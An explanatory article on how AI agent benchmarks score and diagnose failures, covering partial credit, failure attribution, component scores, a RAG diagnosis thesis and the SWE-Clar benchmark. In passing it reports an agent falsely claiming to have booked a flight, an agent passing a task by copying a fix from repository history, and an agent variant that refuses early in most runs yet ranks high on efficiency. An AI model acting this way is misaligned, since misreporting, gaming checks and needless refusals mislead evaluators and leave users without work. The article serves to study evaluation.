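# Headline scores and failure diagnosis in AI benchmarks

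## What a headline score reports and what a diagnosis adds

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The practice is older than AI. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) describes early computing benchmarks that mostly measured how long a machine took to do a fixed job. The paper still classes runtime, accuracy and efficiency as "primary outcome metrics", and treats robustness and reproducibility as secondary. Most AI benchmarks rank systems by a single number, called the headline score or primary metric. A diagnostic metric is a number that the benchmark's makers report alongside the headline score to help explain it, but don't use for ranking.

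Many recent benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads an instruction, uses a tool such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the result and chooses its next step, until it stops or runs out of budget. The harness is the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools, so any score measures the model and harness together. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single problem with set inputs and criteria for success. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including messages, tool calls and edits. The outcome is the state of things after the agent stops, which can differ from the agent's own account. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

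The outcome of a software task is a program, and testers usually check it with acceptance tests. An acceptance test runs the delivered program and checks that it meets a stated requirement, such as that cancelling an appointment frees the slot. A requirement unit is a requirement that testers can check separately from the others. When a script cannot grade the answers, benchmark makers often use a model judge, a language model that grades answers or compares them with a reference.

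### All-or-nothing scores and partial credit

Once the tests have run, there are two common ways to turn a list of passes and failures into a score. *ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from the command line, reports both. Its strict accuracy is the share of tasks in which every required check passes, so a task with nineteen passes and one failure counts for nothing. Its partial-credit score for a task is

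Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score on check i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is that check's weight. With equal weights and checks that simply pass or fail, the formula reduces to the share of checks passed. That is the partial completion score in *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, where a task counts as a success only when its partial score is exactly 1.

The share of test cases passed and the share of tasks passed in full come from the same checks but can differ widely. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 480 software projects from vague product descriptions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 38.2% of the test cases, yet no model produced more than 13 projects that passed every case. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for research agents, runs that scored 0 still passed between 52% and 66% of their test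 cases on average.

Part of the gap between requirements met and tasks completed is arithmetic. If each of ten requirements holds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all ten hold only 35% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the completion rate falls less than this. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 software commissions with about five requirement units each. GPT-6 Astra satisfied 88.5% of the units and completed 67% of the tasks. If its failures had been independent, it would have completed little more than half.

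The argument for the strict rule is that software with one broken part may be useless to the person who ordered it. Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JoyFrontBench*, give the example of a web application that passes most of its criteria, supporting search, filtering and editing, but loses saved changes when the page reloads. Anthropic argues for partial credit on tasks with several components, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately, and results should show that difference.

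Qiao and colleagues' own rule combines elements of both. Before any agent starts work, annotators mark some criteria as mandatory. A core task passes only if it meets all its mandatory criteria and at least 80% of its criteria overall, and the application succeeds only if it runs and every core task passes. Five models averaged 87.7% on graded task scores and 51.5% on application success. The benchmark ranks models by application success and keeps the graded score for diagnosis. This choice made the models look worse but changed their ranking little. GPT-5.6 Sol led on graded scores and came third on success, less than two points behind the leader. On a separate set of 30 problems, almost a third of the failed runs had graded scores of 90% or more.

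Partial credit measures how much of the work is missing, but not whether the agent never learned of a requirement or knew about it and wrote faulty code.

### What went wrong, and why the ranking should ignore it

Requirement capture is the share of the client's actual requirements that the agent found and understood. Evaluators can't observe understanding directly, so they infer it from evidence such as the agent's written specification, its answers to questions about the job, or what it learned from a simulated client (a language model that plays the customer and answers from a fixed set of requirements). An implementation error occurs when a requirement was available and the agent understood it, but the delivered work does not satisfy it. An unrequested feature, or hallucinated feature, is behaviour the agent built, or a requirement it recorded, that no source asked for or implied.

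The headline score should leave out capture, because an agent can learn more of what its client wants and still deliver software that passes fewer tests. In *ICAE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 recovered 73.7% of the requirements hidden from it at the start and Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 69.6%, yet GPT-5.5 passed one percentage point fewer of the test cases. A ranking by capture would put the two in the wrong order for anyone who wants working software, and could reward an agent that asked excellent questions and delivered nothing. Process is also hard to grade reliably. Anthropic advises grading "what the agent produced, not the path it took", because it found that checks on an agent's route, such as a required sequence of tool calls, break easily, as agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen.

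Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue against relying on outcomes alone. An agent may pass a bug-fixing task because it copied the fix from the repository's history. One coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error and another because it deleted an entire branch of the code, yet both score 0. They answer the objection that any success should count by arguing that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave in practice, and that an agent that succeeds through a loophole may not succeed in a different environment. This is a good reason to read trajectories as well as outcomes, but not to rank agents by their trajectories, which Kirgis and colleagues do not propose.

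### Ten requirements, worked through

Suppose a clinic orders a booking system with ten requirements. The agent captures eight of them and implements six correctly, but makes mistakes in the other two. The program accepts two patients for the same slot if they click at the same moment, and the export file drops its last row. The agent misses the remaining two requirements. One was to email patients a reminder, and the program sends none. The other was to show the day's appointments in order of time, and the program passes that test only because its database happens to return them in that order. The agent also adds a loyalty-points page and a dark mode, which nobody wanted.

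| | Satisfied | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Missed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The requirement pass rate is the capture rate times the pass rate among captured requirements, plus the share missed times the pass rate among missed requirements:

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

The all-or-nothing score is 0, because three requirements fail. Those three failures split into one missed requirement, the reminder email, and two implementation errors.

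The agent made two implementation errors. Subtracting the seven requirements it satisfied from the eight it captured gives only one, because the lucky pass on the sorted list hides the other. A diagnosis therefore has to match capture and test results for each requirement.

Quite different agents can also have a pass rate of 0.7. One might capture all ten requirements but code three of them incorrectly. Another might capture only seven and code them all correctly, with none of the other three passing by chance. Both score 0.7 and 0, the same as the clinic's agent, but a developer would want to improve coding and testing for the first agent and the questions put to the client for the second. For the clinic's agent, the formula gives a rough estimate of how much each repair would help. Perfect capture with unchanged coding would raise the pass rate to 0.75, while perfect coding with unchanged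 capture would raise it to 0.9. The first estimate assumes that newly captured requirements would pass as often as those already captured, which the table does not establish.

The loyalty page and the dark mode affect neither score, because both scores cover only the client's ten requirements. Removing the two features, or adding twenty more, would leave the results at 0.7 and 0 as long as the additions broke nothing, but the clinic would have to maintain any extra features. If the agent had written its own list of requirements, the list would also have ten entries, eight real and two invented, so counting them would not reveal a problem. Finding the invented entries would require comparing each one with what the client said.

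Code length is a poor substitute for that comparison. On *ICAE-Bench*, the projects that Claude Opus 4.8 built had 981% as many lines of code as the originals, and those that GPT-5.5 built had 155%, but the two models' pass rates were one point apart. The extra code might add behaviour that the client didn't request, or it might equally be repetitive code for behaviour that the client did want.

### Symptom, stage and cause

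Failure attribution means assigning a failed run to a cause, a stage of work or a particular step. The term covers breakdowns of failures whose claims differ widely in strength, as the example of the clinic's missing reminder email shows.

The symptom is what is missing or wrong in the delivered work, such as an email that is never sent. Test results are enough to establish it. Peng and colleagues sort failures by symptom into wrong output, missing output, programs that did not build or run, and projects without the script needed to start the tests. For Claude Opus 4.8, 387 of the 480 projects gave wrong output somewhere and 120 had output missing, with some projects in both groups. These labels are easy to assign and hard to dispute if the tests are sound. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore first examines whether a recorded failure is the agent's at all. But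 a missing output looks the same whether the agent never knew about the feature or forgot it halfway through, and Peng and colleagues say that forgotten constraints cannot be identified from test results alone.

The stage is the part of the work that first went wrong. For the reminder email, it is gathering requirements, since the agent never learned that the clinic wanted reminders. To establish this, an evaluator needs the trajectory or a separate check of what the agent understood. Finding the first error matters because it can cause others. In *WebArena-Pro*, when a prerequisite check fails, every check that depends on it fails too, so one early error can produce several failed checks. Some researchers look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake in the trajectory that they hold responsible for the final failure.

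For a developer, a useful definition of a cause is a change that would have prevented the failure. An instruction to ask about notifications might have prevented it, and so might a more forthcoming client or a stronger model. A failure with a single stage can therefore have several causes. Reading the trajectory yields only possible causes, and to confirm one, a developer has to make the change and run the task again. Kirgis and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to avoid causal claims unless they have an experiment, or something close to one, that targets a particular intervention.

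In one such experiment, Peng and colleagues changed how agents got example test cases. By default, the agents could get them only by asking the simulated client. When the researchers placed the same examples as files in the agent's workspace, the pass rate of one model, GLM-5.1, rose from 37.4% to 61.8% on a set of 50 smaller projects, so the files would have prevented many of the failures. Better questioning does not explain the gain, because the share of hidden requirements that the model recovered by asking questions fell slightly, from 63.8% to 61.2%. The comparison does not show whether the agent benefited from having examples it could run or from having examples it had never asked for.

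### The case for component scores

In the position paper *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting more than one number. They observe that a coding agent in use combines a model, a harness, the context loaded into it, the environment it works in, and the tests and reviews that feed back into its work. A benchmark runs all of these together and produces one score, which readers then credit to the model. As evidence, the paper lists leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where success ranges from 58.0% in one harness to 79.8% in another. The entries come from different organisations and are not a controlled comparison, but noise is unlikely to explain a spread of more than 20 points when the stated errors are under three.

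Gorinova and colleagues object that a single run can take hours and yields very little information. If one part of the assembly is faulty, the end-to-end score drops, and the developers must remove or swap parts one at a time to find out which. They compare this to software testing. An integration test runs the whole program and resembles real use, but it does not locate the broken part, so programmers also write unit tests for the parts. Gorinova and colleagues want the same for agents, such as tests of how much the context helps or how well the agent keeps to a project's conventions.

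Gorinova and colleagues also object to grading against a single reference solution, because tests based on one programmer's patch can reject a different but valid design. They propose testing the required behaviour and leaving the design open. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) does something similar by basing its tests on a specification of behaviour and having test authors and reference authors work in separate workspaces. Gorinova and colleagues concede that a reference solution is a fair standard when the task is so tightly specified that only one design is reasonable.

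Another objection is that end-to-end scores reflect real usage. The authors agree, and object only to using these scores alone and to treating them as a property of the model. That reply is sound. A further objection is that decomposed evaluations are too expensive. The authors reply that it is more expensive to credit improvements to the wrong part and choose systems on misleading signals, and that adding even one component metric to the headline score would help. They give no figures for this, and the argument will mainly persuade readers who already suspect that they have been fixing the wrong thing. Kirgis and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to accept, which is that having a model judge read existing trajectories a few times costs less than running the agent again.

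The analogy with unit tests is imperfect because a harness has no correct output of its own, whereas a programmer can specify what a function should return without knowing much about the rest of the program. The position paper cites research in which the same harness worked far better with some models than with others. A component that scores well alone may do badly with others, so the paper calls for testing components both separately and together. Components also don't correspond to stages of work. The clinic's missed requirement belongs to the requirements stage, but the fault could lie in the model, a prompt that discouraged questions, or a context file that left out the clinic's earlier messages.

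All six authors work at Tessl, a company in London, and two of their three examples of better grading come from Tessl's blog. They describe component-level evaluation of coding agents as sparse, and their paper reports no experiment showing that component scores help developers repair an agent faster.

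## Whether diagnostic numbers help people find the fault

Component scores are worth producing if they lead people to repair the right part. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) tested whether practitioners who see such scores can identify what is broken, which comes before repairing it. The experiments concern a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, in which a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. A wrong answer can result from the search or the writing, much as a failed software task can result from a missed requirement or faulty code.

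### Two planted faults

Guo planted a fault in each half of the system. The search returned out-of-date documents, and the model made claims that the retrieved documents did not support. Participants read an evaluation report on the system and said what was wrong. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it named both faults.

One version of the report used scores from RAGAS, a tool in which a model judge rates qualities such as an answer's faithfulness to the retrieved text. Guo calls these metrics conflated, because a fault in either retrieval or answer writing changes them. On 500 test questions, the faithfulness score averaged 0.88 with good documents and a strong model. It fell to 0.71 when Guo replaced the top document with a worse one, and to 0.74 when a weaker model answered from the good documents. A developer seeing a score in the low 0.7s could not tell which had happened. A document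 relevance score from another tool, ARES, separated the two much better. It dropped from 0.92 to 0.59 with the worse documents but only to 0.89 with the weaker model, because ARES rates document relevance without using the answer.

The other version, the diagnostic report, gave scores for the stages of the system. These scores measured, for example, whether the documents were sufficient and current, and whether the answer followed from them. In the second study, the scores had generic labels so that the labels would not reveal the fault. Guo does not reproduce the reports, so it is hard to judge how much their wording helped.

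A theorem in the thesis explains why a blended score can hide which stage is at fault. Suppose a system has k stages, each with a quality between 0 and 1. A score is diagnostically complete if two systems with the same score must also have the same quality at every stage. Guo proves that no continuous single score is diagnostically complete when k is 2 or more. For example, a simple average of stage qualities 0.9 and 0.5 is 0.7 in either order. At least k scores are necessary, and they have to respond to different stages, so five versions of answer accuracy would not be enough. But the theorem only covers recovering every stage's quality exactly. Someone who knows the system well may be able to find a fault with much less information, which is why the experiments matter.

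### What the two studies found

In the first study, 24 practitioners read the conflated report and then the diagnostic one. In the second, Guo randomly assigned 32 people to a conflated report, a diagnostic report or no metrics, balancing the groups by experience.

| Study | Metrics shown | Named both faults | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Conflated | 3 of 24 | 12.5% | 2.7–32.4% |
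| First | Diagnostic | 21 of 24 | 87.5% | 67.6–97.3% |
| Second | Conflated | 3 of 11 | 27.3% | 6.0–61.0% |
| Second | Diagnostic | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 48.2–97.7% |
| Second | None | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 12.2–73.8% |

With the conflated report, three quarters of the first group proposed fixing the model's writing first, which would have left the stale documents in place. Guo compared the two readings with McNemar's test, which compares the number of people who improved with the number who got worse, and found p < 0.001. The total rose from 3 to 21, so at least 18 people must have improved, and the result holds however the individual answers pair up.

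Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gain in the first study, but some of the gain may come from practice. Everyone saw the diagnostic report second, after thinking about the same system, and Guo does not mention a group that read the reports in the opposite order.

The second study removes that problem, but its groups are tiny. For diagnostic against conflated metrics, Guo reports p = 0.012 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. That is below the stricter threshold of 0.017 that Guo sets because there are three comparisons. But a two-sided Fisher test on the published counts, 9 of 11 against 3 of 11, gives p = 0.030, which is below only the usual threshold of 0.05. That may satisfy readers who accept Guo's description of this comparison as the preregistered one, meaning the one chosen in advance. For diagnostic metrics against none, Guo reports p = 0.049, while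 the counts give about 0.080.

The second study is moderate evidence that stage scores help more than blended ones, and weak evidence that they help more than no scores. It provides almost no evidence on whether blended scores are worse than none, because those two groups had three and four correct answers. Guo concedes that the samples are too small to settle this, yet later infers that much of the RAG evaluation used in industry is "actively counterproductive". The first study can't support that inference either, since it had no group without metrics.

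### What planted faults can show

Because Guo planted the faults, the correct diagnoses were known in advance. *DiLLS* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting multi-agent systems. Its user study had no established answers against which to mark participants' diagnoses, so participants had to cite evidence for each failure they named. Researchers who test automated attribution also plant faults so that they know the correct answers. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, a two-score rule recovered the planted cause of 91% of 600 synthetic wrong answers.

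A limitation of the experiment is that each fault sat in a stage with its own score, which is where stage scores should work best. Guo estimates that about 15% of failures in deployed systems involve interactions between stages. For example, the search may find the right passage but return so much other text that the model misses it and makes up a claim. A low score for the writing stage would then point to the wrong repair. Adding participants would not address this limitation, because the experiment would still cover only two faults.

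### From naming a fault to repairing it

Two other experiments had results in the same direction as Guo's. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026), ten software developers found the root cause of a coding agent's failure 42% of the time from the raw trajectory, 68% with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and 89% with a structured report containing a diagram, an explanation and recommended fixes. This is weak support for diagnostic scores because each participant saw only one failure in each format, and the structured report stated a root cause that participants may simply have repeated.

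*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether diagnostic reports help people improve an agent. In its system, some agents read a sample of trajectories and propose patterns, and others check each pattern against every trajectory. In one example, 94 of 112 wrong answers that used Python came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. When human experts read a report of such findings and then modified the harness of the agent being diagnosed, performance rose by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 points for experts who had the best competing report (p = 0.016).

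The 14-point difference is more informative than the 30-point gain, because the gain includes whatever the experts would have fixed without any report. But fewer than ten experts worked with each report, and each group read only one, so the difference may be partly due to one report that happened to be unusually good. The comparison is also between two written diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether adding a few numbers to a leaderboard would have helped as much.

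*Beyond the Traceback* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on users' opinions of a diagnosis. A language model rewrote Python's error messages to make them easier to follow, and programmers then tried to fix faulty code. They liked the rewritten messages, but the messages did not reliably help them fix more of the bugs, work faster or make fewer attempts.

### Scores for decisions and scores for explanation

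Guo accepts that a single score can be enough for a decision. A team can sensibly require a score above 0.8 for release, even though it could not learn what to fix from a score of 0.7. Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, base their scoring on this distinction between deciding whether to release a system and finding what to fix. They evaluate agents that query a company's database to answer business questions, such as why revenue changed last quarter.

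The evaluators' primary signals measure whether the agent met the core requirements of the analysis, for instance by using the required table and reaching a figure within an accepted range. Teams use these signals to compare models or prompts. Diagnostic signals, such as how often the agent looked up the database's structure or whether it recovered from a failed query, help teams explain a change in the primary results and decide what to repair next. Before reading either kind, the evaluators check that the run was valid, so that they don't blame the agent for a failed database login.

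Each scorer returns one of four verdicts. Yes counts as 1, partial as 0.5 and no as 0. Unknown means that the scorer could not judge the run, perhaps because nobody had written a reference answer or the log lacked a field. Kolli and colleagues leave unknowns out of the pass rate and report them through a separate coverage rate. If Y, P, N and U are the numbers of each verdict, then

pass rate = (Y + 0.5P) / (Y + P + N)

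coverage = (Y + P + N) / (Y + P + N + U)

Consider two invented agents with 20 runs each.

| | Yes | Partial | No | Unknown | Pass rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12/18 = 67% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Agent B | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8/10 = 80% | 10/20 = 50% |

Agent B leads by 13 points even though agent A has more full successes and more partial ones. If every run without a verdict were a failure, A would score 60% and B 40%. If they were all successes, A would score 70% and B 90%. The lower limit is the pass rate times the coverage, and the upper limit adds the share of runs without a verdict. The two ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these verdicts which agent is better.

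How much excluding runs without verdicts inflates an agent's pass rate depends on why the verdicts are missing. If logs are lost at random, the exclusion removes good and bad runs alike. But if agent B crashes on hard questions and leaves no log, the exclusion removes mostly failures. Publishing the coverage rate at least alerts readers to the problem. Kolli and colleagues recommend this, although their own table of scores on finance questions lists pass rates without coverage.

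*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule in its tests of agents on actions with consequences, such as refunding a customer. Only a fault in the testing infrastructure can leave a run unscored. If the agent calls a tool incorrectly or uses up its budget, the run counts as a failure. In one experiment, infrastructure faults left 194 of 1,980 planned runs without a score. Two of the ten combinations of model and harness were left with only one complete comparison each, and Lin and colleagues published no accuracy figures for them.

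### Why diagnostic rates need not add up to 100%

Lin and colleagues warn against assuming that each failed run is counted in exactly one of their failure rates, as readers often do with such lists. Their headline score counts a run as a success only if the agent gathers the required evidence before each action and then carries out every action correctly. For tasks with several actions in sequence, such as issuing a refund and then notifying the customer, they also report two diagnostic rates. Gap is the share of runs in which required evidence was missing when the evaluator checked an action. Part. is the share in which the agent executed at least one action but did not complete the workflow correctly.

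An agent that refunds a charge without checking it and then never notifies the customer counts in both the Gap and Part. rates. Runs with both faults were common when the model GLM-5.2 ran in the ZCode harness. Gap was 80.3% and Part. was 33.3%, a total of 113.6%, but only 87.9% of runs failed. If every run with either fault failed, at least 25.7% of all runs had both.

The sum of the two measures can also be lower than the failure rate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, running in a harness built with the Inspect software, had 12.1% on each measure, or 24.2% together, while 43.2% of its runs failed. At least 19% of its runs therefore failed with neither fault recorded. A run can fail this way if the model stops without attempting any action.

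Some rates also have different denominators. On tasks with a single action, Lin and colleagues calculate the rate of premature action only among runs in which the agent tried to act. An agent that rarely tries to act can have a high rate based on a handful of runs, and adding that rate to one calculated over all runs gives a meaningless total.

Evaluators who want the categories to add up can assign each failed run to one cause, such as the first fault in its trajectory. But this hides later faults, and a developer who repairs the first may find that the run still fails. Overlapping rates keep that information, as long as the benchmark's makers state what each rate counts and which runs it covers.

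### Turning a diagnostic into a target

Once a diagnostic number is public, developers may try to improve it directly. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Headline scores have this problem too. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues question whether better scores on standard tests of search systems mean a better experience for users. Diagnostic numbers are more vulnerable than headline scores because an agent can often improve one without completing more of its task.

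Kolli and colleagues, for example, ran two versions of an analytics agent, called Fast and Reasoning, on 50 questions, three times each. On the finance questions, Fast scored 74.2% for execution efficiency and Reasoning scored 6.7%. Across all the questions, however, Fast refused early in 73% of its runs and returned real data in 21%, while Reasoning never refused early and returned real data in 73%. An agent that refuses early wastes few queries, so it can rank high on efficiency without returning any data. Fast also failed the validity check, which under the method's own rules means that its quality scores should not be trusted, so the comparison is better as an illustration than as a measurement of the two versions.

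Error counts can mislead in the same way, because an answer can contradict a query result only if the query returned one. The answer contradicted the result in 8 of Fast's 150 runs and 11 of Reasoning's, which makes Fast look slightly safer. As a share of the runs that returned real data, the rate was roughly 25% for Fast and 10% for Reasoning, assuming all the contradictions occurred in those runs.

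Recall@K, a popular retrieval diagnostic, is the share of relevant passages that appear among the first K results. Increasing K can never lower it, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a large K fills the model's context with barely relevant text, which can make the answers worse.

Improving one diagnostic number can also replace one kind of failure with another. When Lin and colleagues moved GLM-5.2 from ZCode to the Inspect harness, failures from acting too early on single-action tasks fell from 66% of runs to 29%, but failures from never acting rose from 1% to 37%. A team trying to reduce premature action would have counted this change as a success, although the overall success rate barely moved.

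The usual reply is to publish diagnostics without ranking by them. Companies can still advertise whichever column they lead, and readers can still sort the table however they like. Showing the headline score and coverage beside the diagnostic protects readers, because Fast's efficiency is less impressive once they also see its refusals. Developers can still try to improve a diagnostic result. A team that finds its agent acting too early should try to fix that, then rerun the whole benchmark to see whether the agent completes more tasks.

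Some checks on process belong in the headline score. Lin and colleagues fail an agent that refunds the right charge without first confirming that it was a duplicate. Kolli and colleagues treat use of the required table as a primary signal. In one of their runs, the agent's revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the reference, but it had used the wrong table and skipped the analysis needed to explain the change. The client has reason to care about the process in both cases, because an agent that skips the check or uses an unofficial table may get the right result this time but not the next.

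## SWE-Clar: testing what the agent understood apart from what it built

The clinic example depended on someone knowing which requirements the agent had captured. SWE-Clar, the October 2026 benchmark of 100 software commissions, tries to find this out by asking the agent. After the agent has talked to a simulated client, one run builds the software and a separate run answers questions about what the client wants. Li and colleagues, from the freelance marketplace Upwork and two universities, use the software as the primary outcome and the answers to help explain it.

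### From an Upwork job to a frozen conversation

Each task comes from an Upwork job on which the client spent at least $4,000. Li and colleagues started with 122 jobs and kept 100 that they could reproduce on a local machine and check with acceptance tests. They dropped design work that is hard to grade objectively. They used GPT-6 Astra to list the requirements that mattered for delivery, based on each client's request and messages. Two reviewers with industry experience then checked that the requirements, questions and tests were consistent.

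The agent starts with an incomplete request and a workspace containing some files and starter code. It can inspect the files and question the client. GPT-5.6 Luna plays the client and has the complete requirements. The client answers focused questions fully but volunteers little. If the agent asks for the whole specification at once, the client asks which part it wants to discuss. The agent decides when to stop asking questions.

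A wrong answer from the client could make the agent appear to have misunderstood, so a second copy of Luna, the supervisor, checks each reply before the agent sees it. The supervisor sends back replies that contradict the requirements, omit something the agent asked for or reveal too much. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies. Revision corrected 46.0% of these, introduced errors into 2.9% that had been right, and left 7.5% wrong, so about one in ten revised replies misinformed the agent. Li and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the 3,857 replies that were not sent back.

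When the agent ends the conversation, the evaluators freeze everything it has learned, and the client answers no more questions. This reflects long projects in which the client is not always available. In the original Upwork conversations where clients added requirements after the first request, an average of 69.2% of the additions came in the first quarter of the conversation. Some other benchmarks let the client give feedback during coding. When Li and colleagues let agents keep asking questions while coding, the share of tasks completed fell from 49% to 26% for Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

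### Why the questions go to a separate run

Two runs start from the frozen conversation. The building run writes the software and has no access to the questions, the answers or the acceptance tests. The answering run answers three to seven questions per task, 512 in all. It can read the project files but can't run commands, change anything or contact the client.

The runs have to be separate because a question can reveal a requirement. An agent that had missed the client's refund rule would learn of it from the question "which cancellations qualify for a refund?" If the same run then wrote the code, the questions would have helped it pass the tests. If the questions came after the coding, the agent could describe what it had built instead of what it had understood from the client.

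A model judge, again Luna, compares each answer with a reference answer. Suppose the client refunds only cancellations that a manager has approved, and never refunds the booking fee. An answer that gives both rules earns 1. An answer that gives the approval rule but leaves out the fee earns 0.5, because it is correct but incomplete. An answer that says every cancellation is refunded earns 0, because it contradicts the client. A promise to follow the client's refund policy also earns 0, because it shows no knowledge of the policy. The judge also gives credit for information in the agent's other answers, and for correct inferences about things the client never said. The clarification score is calculated by averaging the answer scores within each task, then averaging those results over the 100 tasks.

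Counting what the client disclosed is a simpler but poor measure of what the agent understood. Depending on the model, the client had fully disclosed an average of 33.6% to 53.7% of the initially hidden requirements by the end of the conversation, excluding conversations of unusual length. Yet every model passed the tests for more than three quarters of the requirement units, partly because agents can work out much from the files and from partial replies. Agents also misunderstood some of what the client told them. The models answered 2.8% to 6.4% of the fully disclosed requirements incorrectly and another 2.4% to 14.9% only partially.

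Separating the runs has a drawback, because two samples from the same model may interpret an unclear reply differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly on identical tasks and found that the runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions. A correct answer in SWE-Clar therefore shows that the model could work out the rule from the conversation, but it doesn't prove that the run that built the code did so.

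### Results for nine models

The implementation score is the share of tasks in which the software passes every test. The last two columns give failed requirement units as a share of all 512 units, split by how well the model answered the question about the same requirement.

| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score | Failed, answer correct | Failed, answer partial or incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
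| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% | 6.8% | 6.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% | 6.4% | 7.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% | 6.4% | 11.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% | 6.1% | 12.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% | 7.8% | 15.4% |

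With 100 tasks, each implementation score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ten points either way, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. Across the nine models, the implementation and clarification scores have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that they rise together in a straight line. Because there are only nine models, the standard 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.55 to 0.98.

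The share of units that a model answered correctly but built wrongly varies little between models, from 6.1% to 7.8%, and is almost the same for the best and worst models on implementation. Failures on requirements that the model could not fully explain range from 3.5% to 15.4% of units and account for nearly all the difference between strong and weak models. About two thirds of Astra's failed units had correct answers, compared with about a third of GLM-5.3 Flash's. A developer working on Astra would therefore look first at how it turns requirements into code, while a developer working on Flash would look first at what it learns from the client.

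### How scores can agree when single requirements do not

The answers also predict test results for individual requirements, but much less well. When the answer was correct, the code passed the tests for that requirement 86.3% to 91.3% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 73.0% to 88.2% for partial answers and 33.9% to 68.4% for incorrect ones. The published percentages imply that the correlation between answer score and test result across each model's 512 units is below 0.4, and only about 0.12 for Astra.

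This is compatible with a correlation of 0.89 between models, because averages don't show which requirements a model got wrong. Take two invented models with ten requirements each. The stronger one gives a wrong answer only on requirement 1 and fails the test only on requirement 2. The weaker one gives wrong answers on requirements 1 to 4 and fails the tests on requirements 5 to 8. The stronger model scores 90% on both measures and the weaker one 60% on both, yet neither fails a test on a requirement it misunderstood. Generally capable models tend to do well at both explaining and coding, and that is enough to make the averages rise together.

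Averages can hide differences between models in the same way. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) examined 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning questions and found that models with similar accuracy can answer different questions correctly.

Li and colleagues describe two disagreements, both involving Luna. In task 015, an application had to return an empty list when a filter matched nothing. Luna explained the filtering rules but left out this case, so the judge marked the answer partial. The code handled the case and passed. In task 053, Luna correctly answered that badly formed historical data should raise an error, while a valid but empty history should give empty results. But the code converted its input to a list before checking it, so an empty dictionary, which is invalid input, became a valid empty list and raised no error.

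In task 053, the agent stated the rule in the answering run but broke it in the building run. This looks like an implementation error, but the agent may never have formed the rule clearly in the building run. Evidence from that run's trajectory, such as a note about invalid inputs, would make the diagnosis firmer. Astra's code passed in 13 of the 19 cases where its answer was incorrect, and these 13 are also ambiguous. The agent may have worked out the rule while coding, the tests may have missed the relevant case, or the judge may have made a mistake.

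### Supplying what the agent did not know

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the agent's answers. They gave Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash the same 100 tasks under three conditions: no client, the usual conversation, and complete requirements from the start. The complete requirements did not include the private tests or a finished program.

| | No client | After clarification | Complete requirements |
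|---|---|---|---|
| Luna: tasks completed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| Luna: units passed | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Luna: clarification score | 41.4% | 71.8% | 93.1% |
| Flash: tasks completed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Flash: units passed | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |
| Flash: clarification score | 35.1% | 73.2% | 96.2% |

In the usual setting Luna fails 51 tasks in 100. Supplying everything recovers 26 points and leaves 25:

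100 − 49 = (75 − 49) + (100 − 75) = 26 + 25

Flash fails 61, and the same calculation gives 32 points recovered and 29 left:

100 − 39 = (71 − 39) + (100 − 71) = 32 + 29

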